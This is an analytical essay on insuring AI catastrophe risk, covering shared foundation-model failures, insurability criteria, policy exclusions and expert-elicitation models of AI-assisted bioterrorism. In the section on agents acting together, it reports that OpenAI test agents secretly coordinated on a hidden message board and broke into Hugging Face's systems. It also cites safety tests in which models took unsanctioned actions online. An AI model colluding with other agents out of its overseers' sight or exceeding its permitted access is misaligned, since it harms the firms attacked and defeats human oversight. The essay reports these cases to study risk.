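Prices were falling just as AI gave insurers a reason to raise their frequency assumptions. Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, can find and exploit software flaws so quickly that Anthropic restricted access to a small group of large technology firms. It reportedly uncovered thousands of serious flaws in widely used systems. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion article, argues that insurability depends on time as well as probability, because firms need time to repair their systems between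 a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and insurers need that time to adjust their prices.

PHP2Shell gives some evidence that the interval is shrinking. Amazon saw attempts to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out. OffSec, a security training company, says researchers at the firm Wiz, using AI, took a week to build an attack that once took a top team months. The median company that Moody's rates takes 87 days to fix half of its known exploited flaws. If attackers need days and defenders need months, attackers can use one flaw against many more firms before it is fixed, so events become larger as well as more frequent.

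Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) records no losses among the insurer's customers by the middle of 2026 from attacks specific to AI, such as the manipulation of a firm's own AI agents. False messages and voices that people believed caused 85.3% of losses, up from 17.7% two years before. AI has probably contributed by making the deceptions more convincing. These frauds hit one firm at a time, so they add more to ordinary claims than to the catastrophe tail.

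*Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026) reports that the investment manager Man Group judged in July that existing cyber bonds could withstand Mythos. If AI doubled the rate of every catastrophic event without changing the events' sizes, the average catastrophe loss would double, while the 1-in-200-year loss would rise by about 35% on CyberCube's 2024 curve and 73% on Moody's. Both increases are smaller than the existing gap between the two vendors, so a regulator who watched only the 1-in-200-year figure could mistake a doubling of risk for the effect of switching vendors.

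In *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting*, CyberCube asks modellers to account for more than faster hacking by also treating the companies that supply AI models as shared points of failure, alongside cloud providers.

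## Failure of an AI model that many firms share

The AI disaster most similar to what cyber insurers already model is the failure of a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini that other companies build products on. Thousands of firms now rely on a handful of these models. If one breaks down, starts giving wrong answers or leaves the market, many firms lose money at the same time.

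A sudden withdrawal has already happened on a small scale. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, and three days later the US government forced the company to take it offline. It returned on 1 July with new safeguards. *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, CyberCube, September 2026) notes that the US government had never before directly ordered a consumer AI model off the market. Three days was probably too short for many firms to depend on Fable 5. The same order against a model on sale for a year would have done far more damage.

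### From the model to the insurance claim

Several companies usually stand between the developer of a model and the firm that loses money. A cloud platform such as Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry provides access to the model, programmers build on it with a framework such as LangChain, and an application such as Microsoft Copilot delivers it to office workers. A recruitment agency may therefore depend on a model inside software it bought from another company, without ever having dealt with the model's developer.

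The exposure database that a catastrophe model needs is hard to build for AI. A hurricane modeller can record each building's location and construction. Laux and colleagues note that a scan from outside can show that a company uses Claude but cannot easily show what for. A firm that uses it to draft newsletters looks the same as one that uses it to approve loans. Questionnaires help, but the answers go out of date as firms change how they use AI.

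The type of failure determines which policies pay. If the model goes offline, chatbots and coding tools stop working, and firms claim for lost business under their cyber policies, much as they would after a cloud outage. The loss ends when the service returns or the firm switches to another model.

A faulty update is harder to trace. Suppose it makes the model mark down older job applicants and misread some medical records, and nobody notices for three months. The service never stops, so cyber policies may pay nothing. Rejected applicants sue employers, which claim under employment practices cover. Patients sue clinics, which claim under professional liability cover. Software companies that built the model into their products claim under technology errors and omissions cover, which pays when a technology product or service fails a customer. Shareholders may sue directors, who have their own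 policy.

An insurer that tracks accumulation one type of policy at a time would miss most of this. Suppose it has sold four different policies, each with a $5m limit, to each of 6,000 firms that use the model. Its cyber team would see at most $30bn at stake, and nobody would be tracking the company's total of $120bn, though few firms would claim their full limits.

The developer would bear little of the loss. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A firm that paid $60,000 in fees and lost $1m could recover at most $60,000 from the developer. The firm's insurer normally takes over its right to sue whoever caused a loss, but it would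 face the same cap. Developers promise to cover customers against copyright and similar claims, but not against claims for injury or discrimination.

### Six event families and no frequencies

A catastrophe model starts from a catalogue of events. Laux and colleagues have drawn up the beginnings of one for AI, with six families:

| Event family | What goes wrong | An example from the report |
|---|---|---|
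| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way developers build or train the AI breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement with authors over pirated books |
| Output generation failure | The AI gives bad information and a person acts on it | Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government for a report with invented citations |
| Automated decision failure | The AI itself makes a bad decision | An Air Canada chatbot's offer of a refund that did not exist |
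| AI physical perils | A bad decision causes injury or damage | A $243m verdict against Tesla after a fatal crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI, or attack it | The theft of about $25.6m from the engineering firm Arup with a faked video call |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A model or another part of the AI supply chain breaks down or disappears | The withdrawal of Fable 5 |

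The sixth family covers the failure of a shared model directly, but the faulty update described above would also produce claims in the second, third and fourth families. A modeller who simulated the families as if they were independent would underestimate losses in the worst years.

In *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND identify five mechanisms by which losses spread (summarised in Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). One is common model dependency, in which the failure of one supplier reaches all its customers. Another is the universal attack, in which criminals exploit the same weakness in many AI systems at once. AI can also act as a force multiplier for existing cyberattacks, for instance by speeding up the search for software flaws.

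Legal shock, another of RAND's mechanisms, has no close equivalent among hurricanes. A court ruling or enforcement action can make a common practice unlawful for many firms at once. If a court held that a popular way of screening job applicants was discriminatory, every employer that had used it in recent years could face claims, even though no model had malfunctioned. The loss would date from the years of the screening, but insurers would learn of it only after the ruling.

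CyberCube's report gives no yearly rate for any of the six families, no modelled losses and no exceedance-probability curve. No other vendor appears to have published such a curve for AI events. CyberCube's existing cyber model includes cloud outages, so a modeller could treat a model outage as a variant of those. The faulty update has no such starting point.

The tests that developers publish do not supply the missing rates. Ed Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re points out in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* that benchmarks show what a model can do under controlled conditions. Insurers need to know how often models fail and whether they fail together.

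### What 713 incidents say about the tail

RAND's researchers examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) and 249 lawsuits. Misinformation and deepfakes (faked images, voices or videos of real people) made up 599 of the incidents (84%), and 150 of the lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Sellers (2026) observes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that firms that merely use AI barely appear. They are the customers most insurers would be covering.

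The counts provide almost no information about how large or frequent a disaster could be. They don't measure losses in dollars, and many lawsuits never lead to a payment. The known amounts differ by a factor of more than a million. CSIS compares the C$812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline with Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement. A tail index fitted to such a mixture would reflect which cases reached the news more than an insurer's own risk.

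The absence of a disaster so far is also weak evidence. In the four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, no shared model's failure has caused mass insured losses. Four years without such losses would happen about 20% of the time if the annual chance were one in three, and about 99% of the time if it were one in 300. Four years is therefore too short to tell whether the event belongs near the middle of the exceedance-probability curve or far out in the tail. The evidence is weaker still because few firms depended on AI in the first of those years.

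Claims records would help more, but the insurers that sell AI cover have not published them. Lawsuit counts are also rising too fast to give a stable frequency. CSIS cites a 137% rise in American lawsuits over generative AI between 2024 and 2025.

### Berliner's criteria

Insurers have a standard test for whether private companies can cover a risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out its nine criteria in *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). Five are actuarial: losses should occur at random, the largest possible loss should be manageable, the average loss should be moderate, losses should be frequent enough to estimate, and the insurer should know roughly as much about the risk as the customer. Two concern the market and require a premium and a coverage limit that both sides accept. The last two require the cover to be legal and compatible with public policy.

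Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, applied all nine criteria to generative AI for the Geneva Association, a think tank run by insurers. Generative AI did worst on the largest possible loss, the average loss and the gap in knowledge between insurer and customer. They stress that these ratings are subjective. Generative AI is also a very broad category, and a chatbot's wrong answer to one customer has little in common with the failure of a model that thousands of firms use.

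Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, separate the two cases. They condense Berliner's list to six criteria and apply them to individual perils, including hallucination, which is a model's confident production of false statements:

| Criterion | Hallucination | Failure of a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses occur at random | Met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate probability and severity | Met | Partly met |
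| Losses are independent | Met | Violated |
| The largest possible loss has a bound | Met | Violated |
| Both sides can accept the premium | Met | Violated |
| No intentional acts or moral hazard | Met | Met |

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once insured. Leung and colleagues consider the moral hazard criterion met because customers don't control the developer. That seems generous, since customers choose how heavily to rely on one model, and an insured firm has less reason to pay for a second. If the developer bought the policy, it would also have less reason to test its model carefully.

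Independence matters most, because the premium depends on it. Suppose 6,000 firms use the same model, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1m because of AI. The average annual loss is $60m whether or not the losses are related. The table varies how much of each firm's 1% comes from a failure that hits all 6,000 together. It assumes the same 10% return on capital and 27% expense share as the four-event example, with capital equal to the tail value at risk:

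| Share of each firm's risk that comes from the shared model | 100-year loss | Tail value at risk, worst 1% | Premium per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about $79m | about $82m | about $16,000 |
| One tenth | about $72m | about $670m | about $29,000 |
| All | $6bn | $6bn | about $151,000 |

Each firm's expected loss is $10,000 in every row. In the last row, a firm would pay about $151,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1m, which few firms would do. The middle row is more worrying for a regulator. The shared failure there happens once in 1,000 years, so the 100-year loss falls slightly even though the insurer could now lose $6bn.

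### What a contract can repair

Policies with limits always add up to a finite sum, although Leung and colleagues call the possible loss unbounded because the number of customers keeps growing. An insurer can also cap its total payout for any one model's failure. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) proposes dedicated aggregate limits for AI. In the middle row of the table, a $300m cap on the shared event would reduce the premium to about $15,000 per firm, less than if there were no shared risk. But after a shared failure, each firm would collect only $50,000 of its $1m loss.

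Contracts can also make severity easier to estimate. A policy can pay a fixed sum for each day that a named model is offline, so the insurer does not have to predict each customer's loss. Similarly, Munich Re's aiSure pays if an AI system misses a target, such as an error rate, that the insurer and the customer have agreed on. With either design, the insurer must still estimate how often the trigger will occur. Deductibles and audits can reduce moral hazard.

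No insurance clause can make losses independent when they have the same cause. A firm can depend less on one model by keeping a second ready, and an insurer can require this, but it works only if the firm can switch and the second model doesn't share the fault. Of the six remedies that Leung and colleagues compare, only a second supplier reduces the correlation between losses. Mutual pools, reinsurance pools, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop spread the loss among more people or over more years, and developers' promises to cover certain claims shift part of it to the developers.

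Catastrophe bonds for AI face another obstacle because investors need a trigger that anyone can check. An earthquake bond can use the earthquake's magnitude, but the length of an outage is a poor measure of the cost of three months of wrong answers.

### Agents that act together

Even a modeller who knew exactly which firms use which model could underestimate how AI losses cluster. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Each agent was meant to work separately from the others. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and broke into its systems.

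METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that the agents coordinated the attack over several days. Investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened.

An insurer that priced 1,200 agents as 1,200 separate risks would have been badly wrong. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent risks a group of equally correlated ones is worth:

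effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of risks and ρ the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,200 agents are worth about ten independent ones. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten here.

The agents all worked for OpenAI on the same test, with their safety guardrails switched off, so the break-in does not show that agents belonging to different companies would cooperate. An insurer would probably have treated the break-in as one event at one customer. But nobody had designed the message board, so a correlation estimated from known connections between systems would have left it out.

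The break-in also shows a gap in policy wording. Cyber policies distinguish between malicious and accidental acts, and an agent that hacks a company to pass a test fits neither category well. CSIS reports that a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised firms to check how their policies define a "user". If that term means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover a rogue agent.

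In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, or 8%. An insurer cannot use this figure as a yearly rate because the tests were not ordinary commercial use, and it does not include the cost of each action.

### Exclusions, cover and silence

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy forms for American insurers. Since January 2026 it has offered them optional exclusions for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. ISO forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the new exclusions. On 10 July, eleven days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions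 for AI agents.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went much further in an exclusion for specialty policies such as directors' cover. It bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation could be enough to remove cover. RAND notes that the exclusion would apply both to an executive who exaggerated a company's AI and to one who disclosed too little about it. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to a report by *The Information* that CSIS cites. Some approved exclusions may go unused. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it.

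A smaller group of insurers names AI as a covered risk. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. In October 2024, AXA XL added an endorsement to its cyber policy that covers poisoned training data, infringement of data rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act. The endorsement applies only to firms that develop or run their own generative models, so it does not cover a firm that simply uses ChatGPT. Two specialists, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sell stand-alone policies with limits of up to $25m and $50m respectively.

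Leung and colleagues used insurers' public statements to check 26 policies, endorsements and exclusions against 55 AI threats. None covered losses that accumulate across many policyholders when one model fails. Their companion study of 3,054 real incidents found that seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, although none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent peril. Insurers may be choosing risks they can measure and cap, which is sensible for them but leaves the most common losses with little cover.

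Most insurers neither include nor exclude AI explicitly, so it is silent cover in their policies, as hacking was in the property policies that paid for NotPetya losses. AIUC estimated in July that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is silent, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it benefits from a high estimate, but RAND also found the silent group to be the largest. When a policy doesn't mention AI, a claim is possible and a dispute is likely, so a modeller who forecast the damage perfectly would still not know how much insurers must pay.

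### Are the worries exaggerated?

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect concerns about insurability to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that many existing liability policies already cover AI without mentioning it, and that explicit AI coverage will grow as cyber insurance did.

Gallagher Re and RAND are more worried. Gallagher Re warns in a white paper that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries faster than existing methods can handle, according to Bolivar in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. The broker earns money by arranging cover for such accumulated losses and wrote the paper with Testudo, which sells AI insurance. RAND sells no such product, and its concern is partly different. It fears that policies' silence on AI will leave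 policyholders and insurers fighting over what they agreed.

Abraham and Sharkey have good evidence for ordinary losses. Hallucination meets all six of Leung and colleagues' criteria, and several insurers already quote prices for it. In a survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *Silent AI risks finally make some noise*, 2026), yet the market has kept working.

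The comparison with cyber insurance is less reassuring for large losses, because that market grew partly by excluding some of its worst events, such as the largest state-backed attacks. CSIS estimates that it also took about twenty years to mature. Silent cover is unreliable too, since regulators have already approved so many exclusions.

CSIS argues that AI accumulates losses in a way cyber does not, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others running the same software. NotPetya and CrowdStrike are both counterexamples. AI and cyber failures are better compared by how long they last. CrowdStrike's faulty update cost insurers relatively little because firms noticed it at once and recovered quickly. The outage or withdrawal of an AI model would probably be similar, and existing cyber models could be extended to price it. But a faulty update that nobody notices could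 keep adding victims for months.

Leung and colleagues say it would count against their view if a major developer's failure caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market. The correlation problem would then be smaller than it now looks.

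## AI-assisted pandemics and mass attacks

Cyber modellers have two dozen past catastrophes to study, and RAND could count several hundred AI incidents. But there are no recorded losses from an epidemic started with AI's help, so modellers have to rely on people's judgement to estimate how often one would occur.

Nuclear engineers faced a similar gap. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants, and proposes the same approach for AI. Expert elicitation collects such judgements by a fixed procedure so that others can check and combine them.

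### From judgement to a loss curve

Few people can say how likely an AI-assisted attack is, but a specialist may have a reasonable view of one step in it. Modellers therefore split the path to harm into steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a version for the research organisation SaferAI, built on four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

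The chance of success is the product of the chances of the steps. The modellers first estimate every quantity for a world without AI, using past incidents and the historical frequency of similar events, and a specialist reviews their figures. A panel of experts then re-estimates most of the quantities for AI at about five levels of ability, each defined by the hardest task on a standard test that the AI can reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for every quantity from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values together, which produces a distribution of yearly harm.

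Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps also multiplies the errors in those estimates. If an attack has five steps, each with a 30% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 0.24% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 45%, this rises more than sevenfold, to 1.8%. But experts who overestimated the attacker's chance at every step by a factor of 1.5 would raise the estimate just as much, even if AI had no effect.

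The factors can also be correlated. Suppose it is equally likely that attacks are hard, with ten attempts a year and a 1% success rate, or easy, with 100 attempts and a 10% success rate. The true average is about five successes a year, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives only about three. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out this link between success and the number of attackers. They also expect to underestimate the total when harm is fat-tailed, because their ranges describe uncertainty about averages, not the spread of individual disasters. They recommend modelling the tail separately.

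SaferAI applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine attack scenarios. Nine security experts estimated AI's effect on one scenario, and language models simulating experts provided estimates for all nine. In seven scenarios, the AI of the time raised expected harm. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more when the AI was more capable. Unlike probabilities, quantities aren't capped at 100%, so they drive the tail of the loss distribution. The team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers yet.

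### A model of one kind of epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a similar model, built for the policy institute GovAI. It covers "lone wolves", meaning at most five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation behind them, and defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. Its six factors are the number of people with the necessary education and money, the share who could make a known virus, the share who could do so without being stopped, the share who would try, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

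Righetti estimates a yearly chance of 0.15% without further help from AI. The estimate rises to 1.05% if AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps to produce workable attack plans. Most of the increase comes from the roughly 20 million science graduates who could afford to try. In the model, the share of them with the skill rises from 1% to 11%, and the number who would try in a given year doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 per million capable graduates. These changes raise the group's contribution 22-fold, from about 0.04% a year to about 0.9%. Without the assumption that easier attacks tempt more people, the contribution would be half as large. Righetti includes willingness to attack among the factors with weak evidence.

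To get an exceedance-probability curve, a modeller needs a distribution of deaths. Righetti puts the average epidemic at 2.5 million deaths, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. A lognormal curve fits those figures well and gives the following return periods:

| Deaths in a year reach | Without AI's help | With AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 700 years | about 100 years |
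| 1 million | about 1,300 years | about 190 years |
| 10 million | about 13,000 years | about 1,900 years |

The 100-year loss is zero in the first case, because the yearly chance of any such epidemic is below 1%. In the second case it is about 100,000 deaths. Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to review the model. Their median estimate of the yearly chance with the same AI was 0.6%, which makes the 100-year loss zero again. A regulator who relied on the 100-year loss would see either no risk or a great one, depending on whether a judgement of the yearly chance fell just below or just above 1%.

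Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI's help (90% range 146 to 35,000) and 14,000 with it (1,200 to 305,000). These central figures are medians, but an insurer needs the mean, which the high estimates pull upwards. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the means are about 8,000 and nearly 60,000, around four times the published figures. The reviewers' median with AI's help was 8,000, with a range almost as wide as Righetti's, so the same correction would apply.

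### What the epidemic forecasters said

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), written for the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the largest survey on the subject and covers a broader question. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 of the 46 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI had certain abilities.

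The probabilities below are the experts' medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, so multiplying each probability by 100,000 gives the minimum expected deaths a year that the forecast implies. The last column uses Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths instead.

| Assumption | Yearly chance | Return period | Minimum expected deaths a year | Expected deaths at 2.5m per epidemic |
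|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 333 years | 300 | 7,500 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 67 years | 1,500 | 37,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 80 years | 1,250 | 31,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 250 years | 400 | 10,000 |

The safeguards in the last row are controls that stop users from tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

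These figures can be used to put a price on a precaution. Righetti values 12,000 deaths at about $100bn, or a little over $8m each, within the range of the value of a statistical life (the money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one life). With the minimum figures, the safeguards save 850 lives a year, worth about $7bn. If an epidemic kills 2.5 million people, the safeguards save about 21,000 lives a year, worth nearly $180bn. Both calculations use the same expert probabilities, so the 25-fold difference comes entirely from the assumed size of the epidemic.

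Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, before the study came out, the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. Taken literally, the experts' 1.5% forecast then applied, which implies a return period of 67 years instead of 333. But the experts may have treated the test as a sign of practical laboratory ability, and an AI can answer questions about experiments without being able to teach a beginner to carry them out.

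### A trial of one step

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that practical ability directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together imitate making a virus. One randomly chosen group could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off, while the other had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

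Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and usually got further through the other tasks before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

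So few people finished the core tasks that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The trial is more informative about large effects. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, which excludes the 10-point gain in Righetti's laboratory threshold. The comparison is imperfect because Righetti's threshold concerns science graduates working for three months on a complete influenza virus, while the trial used simpler, separate tasks. Still, AI from mid-2025 probably fell short of the threshold.

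Hong and colleagues studied only one step towards causing an epidemic, and only one kind of participant. They supplied the laboratory and materials, and they did not test trained biologists, who could recognise a wrong answer from the AI. A trial of volunteers also cannot measure how many people want to start an epidemic. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey covers every step, but it relies on opinion.

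### Checking the forecasters

The trial also gave forecasters something to be wrong about. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict its results in advance:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
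| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virus specialists' forecasts were the least accurate, though the groups were small. Across this study and the earlier survey, experts expected AI to take longer to pass written tests than it did and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab. An insurer therefore cannot correct their forecasts by shifting them all in the same direction.

The same forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their definition was wider than the earlier survey's because it included any outbreak that caused $1tn of damage. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, or from a return period of 20,000 years to one of 100 years. This is a 200-fold spread, while Guy Carpenter's three cyber vendors differed by a factor of 2.3 on the 1-in-200-year loss.

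The price depends on how an insurer combines such estimates. The median stays the same however high the highest estimates are. SaferAI's simulation draws on one expert at a time, so high estimates count in full toward the average. For example, the equally weighted average of 0.005%, 0.3% and 1% is 0.44%, nearly 50% higher than the median of 0.3%.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Their estimate may be a better guide, but predicting an eight-week trial well is only weak evidence of skill at predicting a rare attack.

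Direct evidence will not soon settle whether the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1.5% or 0.3%. The chance of going fifty years without one would be 47% at the higher rate and 86% at the lower.

### The average size of an epidemic

The price depends as much on the number of deaths per epidemic as on how often epidemics occur. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The average death toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. The Black Death accounts for almost 40% of all the deaths.

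If the average epidemic death toll were finite, the largest epidemic's share of total deaths would shrink as the list of epidemics grew. Cirillo and Taleb found no sign of this. They estimated a tail index of about 0.6 (they report its inverse, 1.62), and an unbounded loss with a tail index that low has an infinite average. Its tail value at risk is also infinite, and *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out that this makes the measure hard to interpret as a capital reserve.

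But an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, about 7.7 billion in 2020, so the average death toll must be finite even though the data make it look infinite. The deadliest epidemic on the list killed about 140 million people, so the data cannot show whether the curve stops at 7.7 billion or continues forever.

Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by stretching the scale, a method they had described in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015). They replaced each death toll Y with a transformed value Z:

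Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

where L is the smallest toll considered and H the world's population. The formula barely changes tolls like those in the historical record, but it moves the population limit out to infinity:

| Deaths, Y | Transformed value, Z |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million |
| 137.5 million (the Black Death) | about 139 million |
| 1 billion | about 1.07 billion |
| 3.85 billion | about 5.3 billion |
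| 7 billion | about 18.5 billion |
| 7.7 billion | infinite |

Cirillo and Taleb then fitted a power law to the transformed values, which have no ceiling and so can have an infinite average without contradiction. Converting the fitted curve back into deaths restores the ceiling and makes the average finite. They call this average the shadow mean because it can't be seen directly in the data. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they put it at 20.1 million deaths, compared with a plain average of 13.9 million. With smaller epidemics included, the shadow mean is 7 million and the plain average is 4.9 million.

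The published shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths appears to be too low. The paper's power law for epidemics above 200,000 deaths has a scale of 1.17 million deaths, and putting that scale into the paper's formula gives about 57 million. The published figure uses a smaller scale, already reduced to allow for the many epidemics below the threshold. Weighting it again by the share of epidemics above the threshold, which gives 7 million, counts the rarity of large epidemics twice. Counting it once gives an average of about 20 million deaths over all epidemics.

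Neither number is precise. If the tail estimate changes by one standard error in either direction and the scale stays fixed, the 57 million becomes about 14 million or about 150 million. The ceiling makes the average finite, but the average is still hard to estimate.

Corral (2020) disputed the power law itself, showing in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* that a lognormal curve fits all 72 epidemics well. Simulated lognormal data reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb took as signs of an infinite average. A power law held up only for the 21 largest epidemics, and its estimated index kept changing with the cut-off. In a longer paper that year, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral concluded that a power law is possible but that the evidence does not settle it. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) adds that calculating averages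 from an uncapped power law is absurd because the population limits deaths. Cirillo and Taleb used their transformation to account for the same limit.

The dispute matters less for a price than it seems to. Corral's lognormal curve has a finite average of about 25 million deaths, but more than half of that comes from impossible epidemics that kill more people than exist. Capping the toll at the world's population reduces it to about 14 million:

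| Method | Average deaths per epidemic |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the 72 epidemics | 4.9 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb, as published | 7 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb, rarity counted once | about 20 million |
| Corral's lognormal, capped at the world's population | about 14 million |

Every curve fitted to past epidemics gives a higher average death toll than the historical record, because the worst possible epidemic has not happened yet. If the average epidemic above the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold killed 57 million people, the Institute's 1.5% forecast would imply about 850,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 37,500 using Righetti's average. Both figures are based on natural epidemics, most of which happened before modern medicine, and a deliberately made disease could be milder or worse.

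### Prices that age within a year

Catastrophe modellers can adjust hurricane frequencies gradually as the sea warms, but AI can change too quickly for annual pricing. If an insurer prices a policy in January using Righetti's 0.15% chance and AI passes both thresholds in July, the average chance over the year is 0.6%, four times the figure used to set the premium.

SaferAI's method is meant to cope with this. Its experts estimate the risk for each level of test performance in advance, so when a new model appears, the insurer can look up its score and use the matching estimate. But the trial showed that test scores can be a poor guide to harm. A test also can't distinguish between models that solve every task in it.

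Asking the experts again is slow because completing one SaferAI scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the risk in question. Language models can supply estimates much faster. In the cyber study, the models' probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were lower and their ranges narrower, particularly for very capable AI. A price based on the models' estimates would be cheaper to update, but those estimates might be overconfident about the tail.

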